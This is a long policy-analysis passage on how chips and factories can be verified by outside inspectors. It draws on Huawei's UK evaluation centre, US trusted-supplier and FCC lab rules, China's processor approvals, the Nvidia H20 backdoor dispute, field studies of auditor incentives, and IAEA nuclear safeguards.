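Checking a chip against its layout file is harder than checking a software binary, because a reviewer can copy the binary and compare it bit by bit with almost no effort and without destroying anything.

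### Poor engineering and limited assurance

The reviewers were good at finding faults. In 2018, they completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to the operators, including basic ones such as default passwords.

They also compared two versions of the software for a 4G base station. The older one contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four different versions. The newer one had only six copies, but it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known vulnerabilities, some dating back to 2006. In places, programmers had redefined the name of a safe function for copying memory so that it called an unsafe one. The Board suspected that some developers were hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

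British officials first demanded proper control of software versions in 2010. The centre described many of the failings in a 2016 report, but Huawei rejected its findings at the time. In 2018, the company promised to spend $2 billion over five years to reform its engineering, but the Board called this an initial budget for activities that Huawei had not yet specified.

The Board therefore gave only "limited assurance" that the risks to national security could be managed in the long term. It could give this assurance only because British officials understood the defects fairly well from the centre's work. Two years later, the Board reported that Huawei had fixed every vulnerability the centre reported in 2020, but that the centre had still seen no overall improvement in the quality of the software.

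### Why the findings did not settle the question

NCSC did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects. Darroch had reached a similar view in 2013, when he wrote that genuine design weaknesses or coding errors could explain every vulnerability found by then. This cleared Huawei of one suspicion but did not make its equipment safer. Attackers, including China's intelligence services, could exploit a careless error they knew about as easily as a planted one, and without Huawei's help.

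The UK government's *Proposals to issue a designation notice and designated vendor direction for Huawei* (2022) summarises Huawei's argument that its products faced more scrutiny than those of other suppliers, and that the government could not show they were any worse. This is a good argument, because hundreds of faults in one company's code are hard to interpret unless someone examines its competitors' code as closely. The government answered that Huawei's combined risks significantly exceeded those of other vendors and that it could not manage them by putting every vendor under the same oversight. The government may have been right, but its formal notice against Huawei includes no comparison of code.

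That notice, the UK government's *Designation Notice under section 105Z8 of the Communications Act 2003*, lists the Banbury findings as one reason among several, so little of the case depended on testing. The first two reasons concern China. The government expected Chinese state actors to keep attacking British networks, and it argued that Chinese law lets the state order companies, or individual employees without their employer's knowledge, to do harmful things. A Huawei engineer could therefore be ordered to add a hidden function later, which a review of the current software could not detect.

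Huawei denied that the state could compel it in this way. The disagreement was about Chinese law and politics, so laboratory work could not resolve it.

The Board's 2021 report describes no trial in which someone hid a backdoor for the reviewers to find, as Puschner's team did with changes to chips. The many ordinary bugs the centre found are evidence of skill, but they can't be used to estimate how often it would have caught a careful saboteur. The case shows that a suspected supplier under enough commercial pressure will give foreign reviewers its code for a decade, and that reviewers on its payroll can criticise it severely. Another supplier might not agree to such a review, especially one with less to gain from the buyer's market.

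### After the decision to remove Huawei

In January 2020, the British government still planned to keep some Huawei equipment in its networks, within limits, and that plan relied heavily on the centre. American export controls then disrupted the plan and accidentally came close to shutting down the centre, although the United States had no seat on the Board. The United States had put Huawei's British company, which owned the centre, on its Entity List in 2019. In May 2020 it restricted the supply of items made with American technology, and NCSC concluded that Huawei might no longer be able to send its own products and designs to Banbury. On 1 November, Huawei moved the centre into a new company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, which was not on the list but still belonged to the group.

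The sanctions also cut Huawei off from the chips it had designed. NCSC expected the company either to fit other firms' processors into old designs or to develop chips with new, hastily made tools that used little American technology. The centre would then have had to examine the chip design tools as well as the products. NCSC doubted the centre could hire enough people and warned that gaining confidence in the new equipment might be impossible. This model of verification reached its limit with semiconductors, even with the company's full cooperation.

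In July 2020, UK ministers decided that operators must remove Huawei from 5G networks by the end of 2027, and in October 2022 they made this legally binding on 35 operators. The 2020 decision rested more on changes in Huawei's supply chain than on anything the reviewers found that year. A Huawei spokesperson quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Consults on Plans to Restrict Huawei's Involvement in Telecoms Networks* instead blamed political pressure and asked for decisions based on facts.

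The 2021 report was the last to be published. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* reports a claim in *The Telegraph* that Nadine Dorries, then culture secretary, chose not to publish the next one, although work in Banbury continued. According to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*, the government later ended the oversight committee and said that "stronger departmental governance arrangements" had replaced it. Operators still had Huawei equipment in their networks, but outsiders could no longer see the evaluators' findings.

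British policy has since moved further towards judging suppliers by who they are. *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) describes amendments that would let ministers bar a technology vendor from sectors such as energy, water and health. The government would not have to name the vendor or send it a copy of the order, whereas Huawei received the reasons against it and could answer them.

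### The Pentagon's trusted suppliers

For chips made to order, the United States Defense Department relies on its own Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), which inspects American suppliers and accredits those it considers safe. DMEA accredits factories, whereas accreditation in ISO standards applies to the laboratories that check them. Because DMEA belongs to the buyer, this is a second-party check, which suits a customer that only has to convince itself.

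In slides for a defence conference, Chesebrough (2024) listed what the programme should provide: protection against tampering and reverse engineering, a supply that outlasts the commercial life of the product, and an unbroken chain of custody for classified and unclassified parts. Electronics360's *GlobalFoundries becomes DoD trusted supplier* (2023) reports that the chipmaker had to show strict security processes, equipment and oversight to get its factory in Malta, New York, accredited in 2023. These demands resemble those of a Common Criteria site audit, and neither set requires anyone to compare finished chips with their layouts. DMEA presents its list of suppliers as the result of an examination against set criteria, not as an endorsement.

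The US Department of Defense requires a trusted supplier only for chips that are custom-designed, custom-made or tailored for a specific military use, according to the rule quoted in Global Military Communications' *US Department of Defense expands Mercury Systems Trusted Supplier accreditation* (2017), so the requirement does not cover an off-the-shelf processor in a military computer.

The range of chips that accredited suppliers can make also depends on which factories exist in the United States and want the work. The Malta accreditation included GlobalFoundries' 12 nm process. The company had given up developing a 7 nm process in 2018, when TSMC in Taiwan was already producing at that level. Military orders are tiny compared with those for phones and data centres, so the Department of Defense could not persuade a leading foundry to run its factory around military security rules. The accredited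 suppliers therefore could not make the most advanced chips.

In response, the department began to promote "quantifiable assurance", which means collecting evidence about a chip from design checks, tests and manufacturing data so that it need not trust a commercial factory as a whole. This brings the department closer to the laboratory methods and sampling problems described earlier. It has also paid for secure manufacturing capacity at home. In September 2024, the government awarded Intel up to $3 billion for Secure Enclave, a programme to make advanced chips for defence, and in August 2025 it took a stake of about 10 percent in the company. The American government is now Intel's customer, inspector and part-owner, which might reassure its own military but would not reassure foreign buyers of Intel's chips.

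### China's approved processors

China's government also relies on a state evaluator, the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, which publishes lists of processors and operating systems it has found "secure and reliable". The first list, published in December 2023, had 18 processors, all from Chinese companies. At about the same time, the finance and industry ministries told government offices to include this standard in their requirements when buying computers. The *Financial Times* reported in March 2024 that the policy would push Intel and AMD processors out of government computers.

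To apply, a company has to submit its full development documents and code. According to the same newspaper, the evaluators give considerable weight to how much of the design, development and production takes place in China, so a foreign processor could pass every technical test and still do badly. Some approved chips use instruction sets that originated abroad, including Intel's, so a product on the list may still contain foreign technology.

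Western security researchers have linked the centre to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Foreign firms have nonetheless dealt with it. In 2003 Microsoft agreed to let it examine the Windows source code, a more limited form of the access Huawei later gave evaluators at Banbury in Britain. In both countries, an evaluator tied to an intelligence agency reads a foreign company's code. Each government considers its own arrangement a sensible precaution, but foreign suppliers have reason to fear that their secrets will leak or that the result is already decided.

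### Who could have checked the H20?

The 2025 dispute over Nvidia's H20 accelerator is the closest there has been to a real test of the need for a neutral verifier. Washington had stopped sales of the chip, which Nvidia designed to comply with American export limits on China, but let them resume in July. When the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia on 31 July, it cited American calls for tracking functions and said that American AI experts had described the company's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely as mature. The regulator asked Nvidia to explain the risk of backdoors in the H20 and submit supporting documents, but its announcement included no test results.

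A few days after Nvidia's first denial, its chief security officer, David Reber, published a longer answer. He argued that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers could exploit, and compared the idea to the Clipper chip, a 1990s American scheme for encryption with government access. He wrote that features such as finding a lost phone are different because the owner controls them. Chinese state media were unconvinced. An account linked to the state broadcaster said the chip was neither advanced nor safe, and a commentary in the *People's Daily* demanded convincing proof of security.

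The American proposals gave Beijing a reason to ask whether Nvidia's chips had backdoors, but a proposal to add a function doesn't show that a chip already has it. Nvidia's denial was plausible, since the discovery of a backdoor would seriously damage its business worldwide, but the denial came from the company under suspicion.

China's evaluation centre could have examined Nvidia's H20, but Nvidia would have had to send its firmware source and perhaps its layout to a body close to Chinese intelligence. American export controls might have barred the transfer, and Washington would have had no reason to believe a bad result. If an American laboratory had done the work, Beijing would have had no reason to believe a good one. A European laboratory licensed for Common Criteria work might have been acceptable to both sides, since a French one has already audited a Chinese fab. But those laboratories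 mostly test small security chips, and one microscope would take years to image a die as large as the H20's at the speed of Puschner's test. TSMC would also have had to agree to release the layout.

A laboratory could have carried out a more modest investigation. A chip must receive a signal to be shut down remotely and must send one to report its location, so the laboratory could have run H20s on an isolated network and recorded all their traffic. It could also have compared the firmware with source code that Nvidia supplied, much as the Banbury reviewers tried to do. Chinese buyers could have done the network test themselves. That test would have found an ordinary tracking function but could have missed a trigger hidden in normal data. Nvidia could not prove to anyone that its chips had no backdoors at all, so a regulator that demanded such proof could keep the case open as long as it liked.

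Beijing may also have had trade motives, which no laboratory could address. In the following weeks, officials discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20, which helped domestic chipmakers. If the security complaint was partly a trade measure, a clean report from a neutral verifier would have removed the stated reason for the pressure but might not have ended it. The public evidence is not enough to separate the security motive from the trade motive.

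### Laboratories excluded by nationality

The United States has similar suspicions about the laboratories themselves. Electronic devices that emit radio signals need authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before sale, based on test reports from laboratories it recognises. In May 2025, the FCC adopted an order barring laboratories, certification bodies and accreditation bodies that are owned or controlled by, or take direction from, a foreign adversary or certain companies on American security lists. A 10 percent stake held by any of these is enough to disqualify a laboratory. The remaining laboratories must disclose owners with 5 percent or more. The government's list of foreign adversaries includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

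The FCC order covers far more products than the January 2026 rule on H200 testing, which requires a laboratory with American headquarters. The FCC estimated that laboratories in China test about 75 percent of the electronics sold in the United States. The order restricts laboratories based on their ownership, so a Western-owned laboratory in Shenzhen could continue testing. But the Commission also proposed a wider ban on laboratories located in adversary countries. In September 2025, it began proceedings to withdraw recognition from seven laboratories that it linked to the Chinese government.

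The Commission argues that a laboratory sees a product's technical details before launch and could pass equipment that it should fail. Both risks are plausible when a hostile state owns the laboratory, and checking owners takes much less work than repeating thousands of tests.

Electronics makers and testing companies objected to the cost, the delays and the loss of capacity if so much testing had to move. The rule also raises an objection of principle, because it can exclude a laboratory that has ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation and a clean record, without any finding that it ever falsified a result. Radio measurements are easy to repeat, so the Commission could have retested samples from suspect laboratories and excluded those whose results it could not reproduce. Retesting would address false reports but not leaked designs.

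A nationality rule works best for a single buyer who wants to keep one country out. If the United States and China both applied one, only laboratories in third countries would qualify, and those could lose their US eligibility by accepting a Chinese investor. A laboratory that meets the US rules is also not necessarily neutral. A Swiss company with no Chinese shareholders would satisfy the FCC's ownership rules even if China did not accept its results.

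## Field studies of auditors: who picks them, who pays them and what they report

Nationality rules determine which laboratories may take part, but not who picks and pays one for a given job. In the schemes described so far, the inspected party usually does both, as when a fab hires the laboratory for its Common Criteria audit. The best evidence on how this affects an auditor's reports comes from outside the chip industry, in studies of pollution control, clothing factories, customs and medical implants.

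An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to go easy on the client, even if neither side proposes anything improper. A factory that gets a harsh report can hire someone else next year, so over time the lenient auditors get most of the work. Price competition adds to the problem because an auditor who already knows what the report will say can save money by skipping the measurements. Harvard Business School's *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, a summary of a research review by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, concludes that outside monitors tend to be more lenient when they have a long relationship with the firm, can sell it other services, or face more competition.

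### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, introduced yearly pollution audits for factories that could pollute heavily. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and water, and sent a report to the factory and the state's pollution control board.

The court had tried to limit the conflict of interest. Each audit team needed four qualified members and fresh approval every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor who filed false reports could lose certification.

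None of this worked well, according to *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (roughly $200 to $300). Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost around 40,000, so many auditors could not have been taking all the measurements. The board barely looked at the reports, and factory owners sued unsuccessfully to abolish the audits because the board did not follow them up.

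The researchers worked with the board to test a different system on all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system for the 2009 and 2010 audits and left 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
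- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 93 percent of plants met the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in boiler smoke, but 59 percent of the repeat readings exceeded it. Auditors placed 73 percent of plants between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, but only 19 percent of the repeat readings fell in that range. A plant just under the limit attracts little attention. Auditors also reported figures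 that were too high for some very clean plants, probably because an auditor who had not measured anything reported a safe number by default.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80 percent, but some continued. Auditors still placed 39 percent of particulate readings in the band just under the limit, where 14 percent of the repeat readings fell.

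Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at the same time. These firms reported more pollution at the plants under the new system, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest auditors. This is encouraging for a field with few experts to choose from, because it suggests that the same auditors will report differently if they are chosen and paid differently.

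About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also had lower average pollution than the comparison group, by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of this was water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the result. When the researchers capped the top 1 percent of readings, the estimated fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they give reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

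The share of readings within the limits barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts and remained above the limit. These plants also faced the greatest risk of punishment, so honest reports changed behaviour where the regulator was ready to act. When the board's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 percent of cases, compared with less than 10 percent when a violation was no more than 1.5 times the limit.

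### Which change mattered?

The experiment cannot separate the effects of the four changes, because every plant under the new system got all of them and the sample was too small to test them separately. One clue is that reported pollution at those plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. But the researchers did not randomise the timing, so something else that changed then might explain the jump. There is also tentative evidence that the repeat checks helped. At plants under the old system, auditors who had recently had a client rechecked reported more accurately.

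Duflo and colleagues argue that the four changes depend on one another. If nobody checks their work, auditors could pocket higher pay or pass some of it back to the plant. Repeat checks are weak if the plant can still choose its auditor, because a reputation for leniency still brings in work. Random assignment fails if the fee does not cover the cost of measuring. This reasoning is persuasive, so the study gives little support for adopting only the cheapest one.

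The researchers tentatively estimated benefits of $7,300 and costs of $1,300 per plant. They warned that the results could fade after two years, for instance if the people doing the repeat checks began to collude with the auditors.

Gujarat kept the main idea of the experiment. The board approved changes in 2012, according to 3ie, which supported the study. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that since March 2015 software has assigned auditors at random across the state, so that neither auditors nor officials can influence the choice. Plants pay a fixed price. J-PAL's account gives no figures on false reports under the statewide system, so the experiment remains the main evidence.

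India's national government adopted random selection of auditors in its Environment Audit Rules of August 2025. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, an article on the Indian law blog Law and Other Things, points out two weaknesses. If an auditor and a government officer disagree, the officer's report prevails, provided the reasons are in writing and a senior official approves. The rules also do not require anyone to publish the audit reports. In late December 2025, the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change was still choosing the agency to run the scheme.

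### Auditors in clothing and electronics factories

Large brands often hire auditors to check whether their suppliers meet standards on pay, working hours and safety. These audits can fail badly. In 2012, a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan that auditors had certified under a respected labour standard only weeks earlier. Locked exits and barred windows had trapped some of the workers.

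Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 suppliers in 66 countries, conducted between 2004 and 2009 by one of the world's largest supplier-auditing companies. They compared different audits of the same supplier, so a supplier's size or industry could not explain differences between the audits. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations.

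| What differed between audits | Change in violations recorded |
|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | 0.6 fewer |
| Someone on the team had audited the supplier before | 0.3 fewer |
| The best-trained auditor had taken one more training course | 0.14 more |
| The team was all women, instead of all men | 0.35 more |
| The team was mixed, instead of all men | Nearly 0.5 more |
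| The visit was unannounced | 0.2 more, possibly by chance |

Each successive audit of a supplier also tended to find fewer violations, presumably because the supplier had fixed some of them. The researchers controlled for this, so the drop when an auditor returned to the same supplier is an additional effect. Teams trained in the auditing company's own courses, on subjects such as how to spot a falsified payroll, found more violations, but having a team member with a graduate degree made no measurable difference. More experienced teams also found more violations, though each extra year of experience added less.

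The study measures the violations auditors recorded, and nobody went back to count the actual ones. A longer list could contain more trivial faults. Still, it is hard to see why a factory would have fewer real violations in the years when it paid for the audit itself.

The 8 percent drop when the supplier paid is small compared with the distortion in Gujarat. One likely reason is that the brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so most suppliers could not choose a lenient auditor. If so, letting the inspected firm pay does much less harm than letting it choose the auditor.

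Independence also has a drawback, because outside auditors can be less thorough when nobody supervises them. *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution* (Palmarozzo, 2023) includes a study of a global clothing brand, done with Short and Toffel. The brand's own employees recorded more violations than the outside firms it hired. The outside firms did better when the brand's employees also did some audits in the same market, or when a different firm had done the previous audit.

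This favours the buyer's own staff only if the buyer wants to know about problems. That brand apparently did, because hidden abuses at a supplier could damage its reputation. A chip buyer who fears sabotage has a similar motive, but the fab has more reason to distrust the buyer's staff. A verifier could use the same method without that bias by having two unrelated teams audit similar sites and comparing their results.

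Palmarozzo also found that remote audits of management systems recorded fewer violations than in-person audits. The gap was smaller when the audit team had visited the site before. Remote audits would suit a fab that wants to keep outsiders away from its machines, but they would probably miss more violations.

### Inspectors hired by the importing country

In preshipment inspection, the government that relies on the result hires the inspector, which reverses the usual arrangement. An importer who declares goods at half their price pays half the duty, and a customs officer may be unable to spot this or take a bribe to ignore it. Several developing countries therefore hired private companies to check goods abroad.

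The exporter presents the goods to the inspection company in the exporting country before shipment. The inspectors check the quality and quantity, compare the price with market prices, and determine which tariff applies. They then issue a report, which customs officers in the importing country can compare with the importer's declaration. Private buyers had long used such inspections to make sure they received what they had ordered, according to *Preshipment inspection*, a chapter in a Commonwealth publication.

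Exporters complained about delays and demands for confidential information. The WTO responded with an Agreement on Preshipment Inspection, which sets rules for governments that use these companies. It contains several safeguards that a chip verifier could copy:

- **Confidentiality.** Inspectors may not ask for manufacturing data on patented, licensed or undisclosed processes, or for a firm's internal costs or profits. The exporter may volunteer such information to make its case.
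- **Conflicts of interest.** The government must ensure that the inspection company has procedures for conflicts with related businesses, with its investors and among its own divisions.
- **Deadlines.** The company must issue its report within five working days of completing the inspection and receiving the final documents, or explain in writing why it will not.
- **Independent review.** An exporter can take a dispute to a body run jointly by organisations that represent exporters and inspection companies. A panel of three, with one member from each side's list and an independent trade expert in the chair, normally decides within eight working days, and its decision binds both the exporter and the company.

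These rules cover commercial disputes, and the panel does not rule on whether one state has deceived another. The confidentiality rule would also limit a fab inspection more than an inspection of shoes or machinery. Inspectors could count packaged chips without learning anything about an undisclosed process, but the wafer records needed to check production could reveal the fab's yield, which is closely guarded.

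Yang (2008), in *Integrity for Hire*, found that countries collected much more import duty after hiring private firms to inspect imports, while growth in their other tax revenue hardly changed. This suggests the inspections helped, since an economic boom or better tax collection overall would have raised the other taxes too.

A second study, *Can Enforcement Backfire?* (Yang 2008), examined how importers responded when the Philippines extended inspection to the smaller shipments they had used to avoid it. The reform covered goods from only some countries, so goods from the others served as a comparison. Importers made less use of small shipments, but many began to send goods through special export zones where no duty applied. Yang could not rule out that total evasion stayed the same. The shift was larger for goods with higher tariffs, where importers had more to gain.

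Chip controls could fail in the same way. If inspectors count the accelerators leaving one group of fabs, buyers have a reason to order from fabs outside the group or to split a design into smaller parts that aren't counted. Accurate inspection reports would not reveal this, because the inspectors would never see the uncounted chips.

Many governments eventually gave up preshipment inspection for customs purposes. The reports were useful only if customs officers acted on them, and the fees paid to foreign companies did little to build a competent customs service at home. Rome (2015), in *The Background Requirements and Future of the GATT WTO Preshipment Inspection Agreement*, criticises the agreement for not ensuring that countries would move to conventional inspection. In 2014, WTO members adopted the Trade Facilitation Agreement, which forbids them to require preshipment inspection for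 tariff classification or customs valuation and discourages new requirements for other types of preshipment inspection.

The practice continues. In April 2026, Cambodia and Pakistan described their arrangements at a WTO session, according to Freight News' *WTO members review preshipment inspection challenges and customs valuation notifications*. In June, members discussed modernising the review body, according to World Trade Scanner's *WTO Customs Valuation Committee Discusses Preshipment Inspection Issues*. The Philippine Bureau of Customs is again studying preshipment inspection, this time to combat smuggling and false declarations.

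### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with industrial-grade silicone instead of the approved medical gel. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries had received its implants by the time they came off the market in 2010, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* (2015). The implants carried European certification from TÜV Rheinland, a German company unrelated to the TÜV laboratory that audits fabs.

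TÜV Rheinland, which had certified PIP's manufacturing process for breast implants, maintained that checking the implants themselves was never its job, Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) reports. Its inspectors announced their visits, so PIP had time to hide the industrial silicone and prepare its documents. A German patient who sued TÜV Rheinland argued that invoices and delivery notes would have revealed the fraud.

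German courts sided with the certifier. An appeal court considered regular, announced inspections enough when nothing suggested wrongdoing, according to Taylor Wessing's *Notified Bodies potentially liable to end users of medical devices rules CJEU*. But announced visits give a dishonest company the best chance to remove anything suspicious. The European Union's highest court ruled in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits or examine devices, as Mezher (2017) explains in *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies*. The court did require them to act on evidence that a device might not comply.

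French courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable for failing to detect PIP's breast implant fraud. In 2013 a lower court ordered it to pay millions of euros, and in 2015 an appeal court overturned that order. CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision* describes a ruling that a suitably thorough inspection could have discovered the fraud and that the certifier's duty extended to patients and distributors. After further Supreme Court decisions in 2018, a Paris court dismissed many plaintiffs' claims and upheld others. TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021) emphasises the dismissals. In the criminal case, French courts treated the certifier as a victim of PIP's fraud, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case*.

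The last German claim ended only in 2023, after more than 240 decisions in the company's favour, by the count in TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023). The threat of damages may make a certifier more careful, but it is a slow and uncertain substitute for checking the product. EU rules now require certifiers of the riskier medical devices to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test samples.

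A fab's site certificate has the same weakness that PIP exploited, because the auditors announce their visits and do not test the product. Surprise visits would help most in catching things that staff can quickly move or hide, and less in catching records falsified over several years. The supplier audits showed no clear benefit from surprise.

### Choosing and paying inspectors for fabs

The most useful lesson for fabs is that the inspected company should not choose its own inspector. The company can still pay, as plants in Gujarat do, if the price is fixed and the result does not affect which inspector gets the next job. Chipmakers, buyers or governments could pay into a fund, and an office independent of the fab could assign the inspectors.

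Random assignment works best with many inspectors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms active in the experiment's first year. In the earlier table, four site audits have certificates that name a laboratory, and two laboratories carried out all four. A fab could build a friendly relationship with both. Random assignment would still stop the fab from dismissing a strict laboratory, but repeat checks would matter more than they did in Gujarat.

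Those checks are easiest when the result is a number. A second team can recount wafers, measure a die or compare purchases of blank wafers with recorded output, and a fund could pay inspectors for accuracy on these items. But two honest inspectors may disagree about whether a guard would respond quickly enough to an alarm. The second team also needs to be independent of the first. Gujarat's engineering colleges never competed for the same plants as the auditors they checked, but chip specialists may work at laboratories that check each other and prefer not to make trouble.

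Few people can tell whether a fab's records make sense, and most of them probably learned to do so at a chipmaker or one of its equipment suppliers. An inspector who used to work at the fab may trust former colleagues too readily. One who used to work for a competitor may be harsher, but the fab will worry about its trade secrets. A verifier could publish inspectors' work histories, bar them from inspecting former employers for some years, and restrict the work they can do after leaving.

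Courses mattered and degrees did not, which suggests that a verifier could also recruit accountants or customs officers and train them to check purchases, shipments and scrap. But the courses covered payrolls and labour law, so this is weak evidence for a chip factory, and a verifier would still need fab engineers to judge whether a claimed yield is plausible.

Rotation involves a similar compromise. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than one year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as a fab inspector would. In the supplier audits, teams with at least one returning auditor recorded about 4 percent fewer violations, so adding newcomers to a team may not prevent the drop. That drop may be acceptable in exchange for knowledge of a complicated plant.

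None of these studies examined inspectors whose government wanted a false report. In Gujarat the regulator wanted accurate readings, and the best-paid auditors earned only about $350 more per audit than the worst-paid. A pay difference of that size would not protect an inspector whose own government demanded a particular answer. Choosing laboratories at random does not reduce this pressure if they are all in one country, so a pool for rival states would have to include inspectors from several countries.

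## Treaty inspections of factories that hold secrets

Two treaty organisations already send inspectors of many nationalities into factories that hold secrets. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague checks, among other things, that commercial plants do not make chemical weapons. Both have had to work out how a foreign inspector can catch a cheating government without learning a plant's secrets, though neither inspects chip factories.

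### Accounting for uranium

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 obliges countries without nuclear weapons to place all their nuclear material under IAEA inspection, a system known as safeguards. Each country declares how much material it holds and where, and must describe a new plant as soon as it decides to build one. Inspectors then compare the description with the building. According to the IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants*, they may photograph the construction work and later walk through the plant with detailed plans, looking for features the plans leave out.

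Enrichment plants are the closest nuclear equivalent of a fab. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power stations need 3 to 5 percent, and weapons typically use about 90 percent. A modern plant raises the proportion by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas in thousands of centrifuges. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* describes enrichment as vital to nuclear energy but also one of the two most sensitive nuclear technologies, because it can produce material for weapons.

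The gas arrives and leaves in steel cylinders, which the operator weighs. For each section of the plant, the books should balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The amount of uranium unaccounted for is rarely zero, because scales have errors and some uranium sticks to the pipes. *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009) says inspectors aim to detect 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in low-enriched or natural uranium within a year, and 25 kilograms in highly enriched uranium within a month. If the unaccounted-for amount approaches 75 kilograms, inspectors may recheck cylinders and look for uranium left in the equipment. If it stays that high, the IAEA may report the matter to its 35-country Board of Governors.

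Accounting becomes less useful as plants grow. Suppose a plant takes in 5,000 tonnes of natural uranium a year, containing about 35,500 kilograms of uranium-235, and can measure it to within 0.2 percent. The error could be 71 kilograms, almost as much as the amount inspectors are trying to detect.

A government that wants to steal material can also falsify the books. *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation* (Rosenthal, Fishbone et al., 2019) describes an operator who removes good material and overstates the uranium in the waste by the same amount. The books still balance, and the false entry is hard to detect because waste is hard to measure. The operator might instead take a little at a time, so that the loss is hidden by measurement error.

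Inspectors make simple checks on many items and more demanding checks on a few. In an example from Rosenthal and colleagues, a store holds 40 cans of plutonium, and the state has emptied four of them. Counting the cans would not reveal this. An inspector who picks 18 at random has about a 90 percent chance of choosing at least one empty can, and can detect it by tipping it to feel its weight. If the state has refilled the cans with something equally heavy, the inspector needs a neutron detector. If it has taken only a small amount from each can, the inspector may have to send samples to a laboratory.

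Seals and cameras reduce the need to repeat measurements. Inspectors put a numbered seal on a cylinder after measuring it, and if the seal is intact at the next visit, they can normally rely on the earlier result. The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge. Cameras can record a storage area between visits, but the lights may fail or something may block the view. A determined state could also open a container without breaking the seal. Inspectors therefore sometimes measure sealed material again.

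### What Iraq hid, and the Additional Protocol

These measures check material that a government has declared. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and during the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly accounted for the reactor fuel at its Tuwaitha research centre. Meanwhile, Iraq was working on enrichment in other buildings at the site and elsewhere in the country. The inspectors discovered the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, when a United Nations resolution gave them much wider access. *Profile of World Uranium Enrichment Programs* (Laughter, 2009) reproduces photographs of what was left, including centrifuges and wrecked calutrons, which separate isotopes with magnets.

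The inspectors had accounted for the declared fuel broadly correctly, but they had looked in the wrong places. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that a country can add to its safeguards agreement. More than 140 countries now have an additional protocol in force.

The protocol requires a country to declare activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making centrifuge rotor tubes. It must also report exports of listed equipment, including the quantity and where the buyer intends to use it. Inspectors can ask to see any place on a nuclear site and can visit other declared locations to settle questions. They can look around, use radiation detectors, examine records and wipe surfaces with a clean cloth. A laboratory can identify uranium particles smaller than a thousandth of a millimetre on the cloth, so a few specks of highly enriched uranium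 can expose a plant that claims to make only reactor fuel.

Inspectors who are already on a nuclear site for other work normally get access within two hours of asking. Otherwise, they give 24 hours' notice. A government can ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets or designs that would help others build weapons, but it must say in advance which areas this concerns and why. As Durst and colleagues explain, the government may not use the restrictions to keep inspectors from reaching a credible conclusion. If inspectors see too little, they can come back under clearer terms, and the dispute may go to the board.

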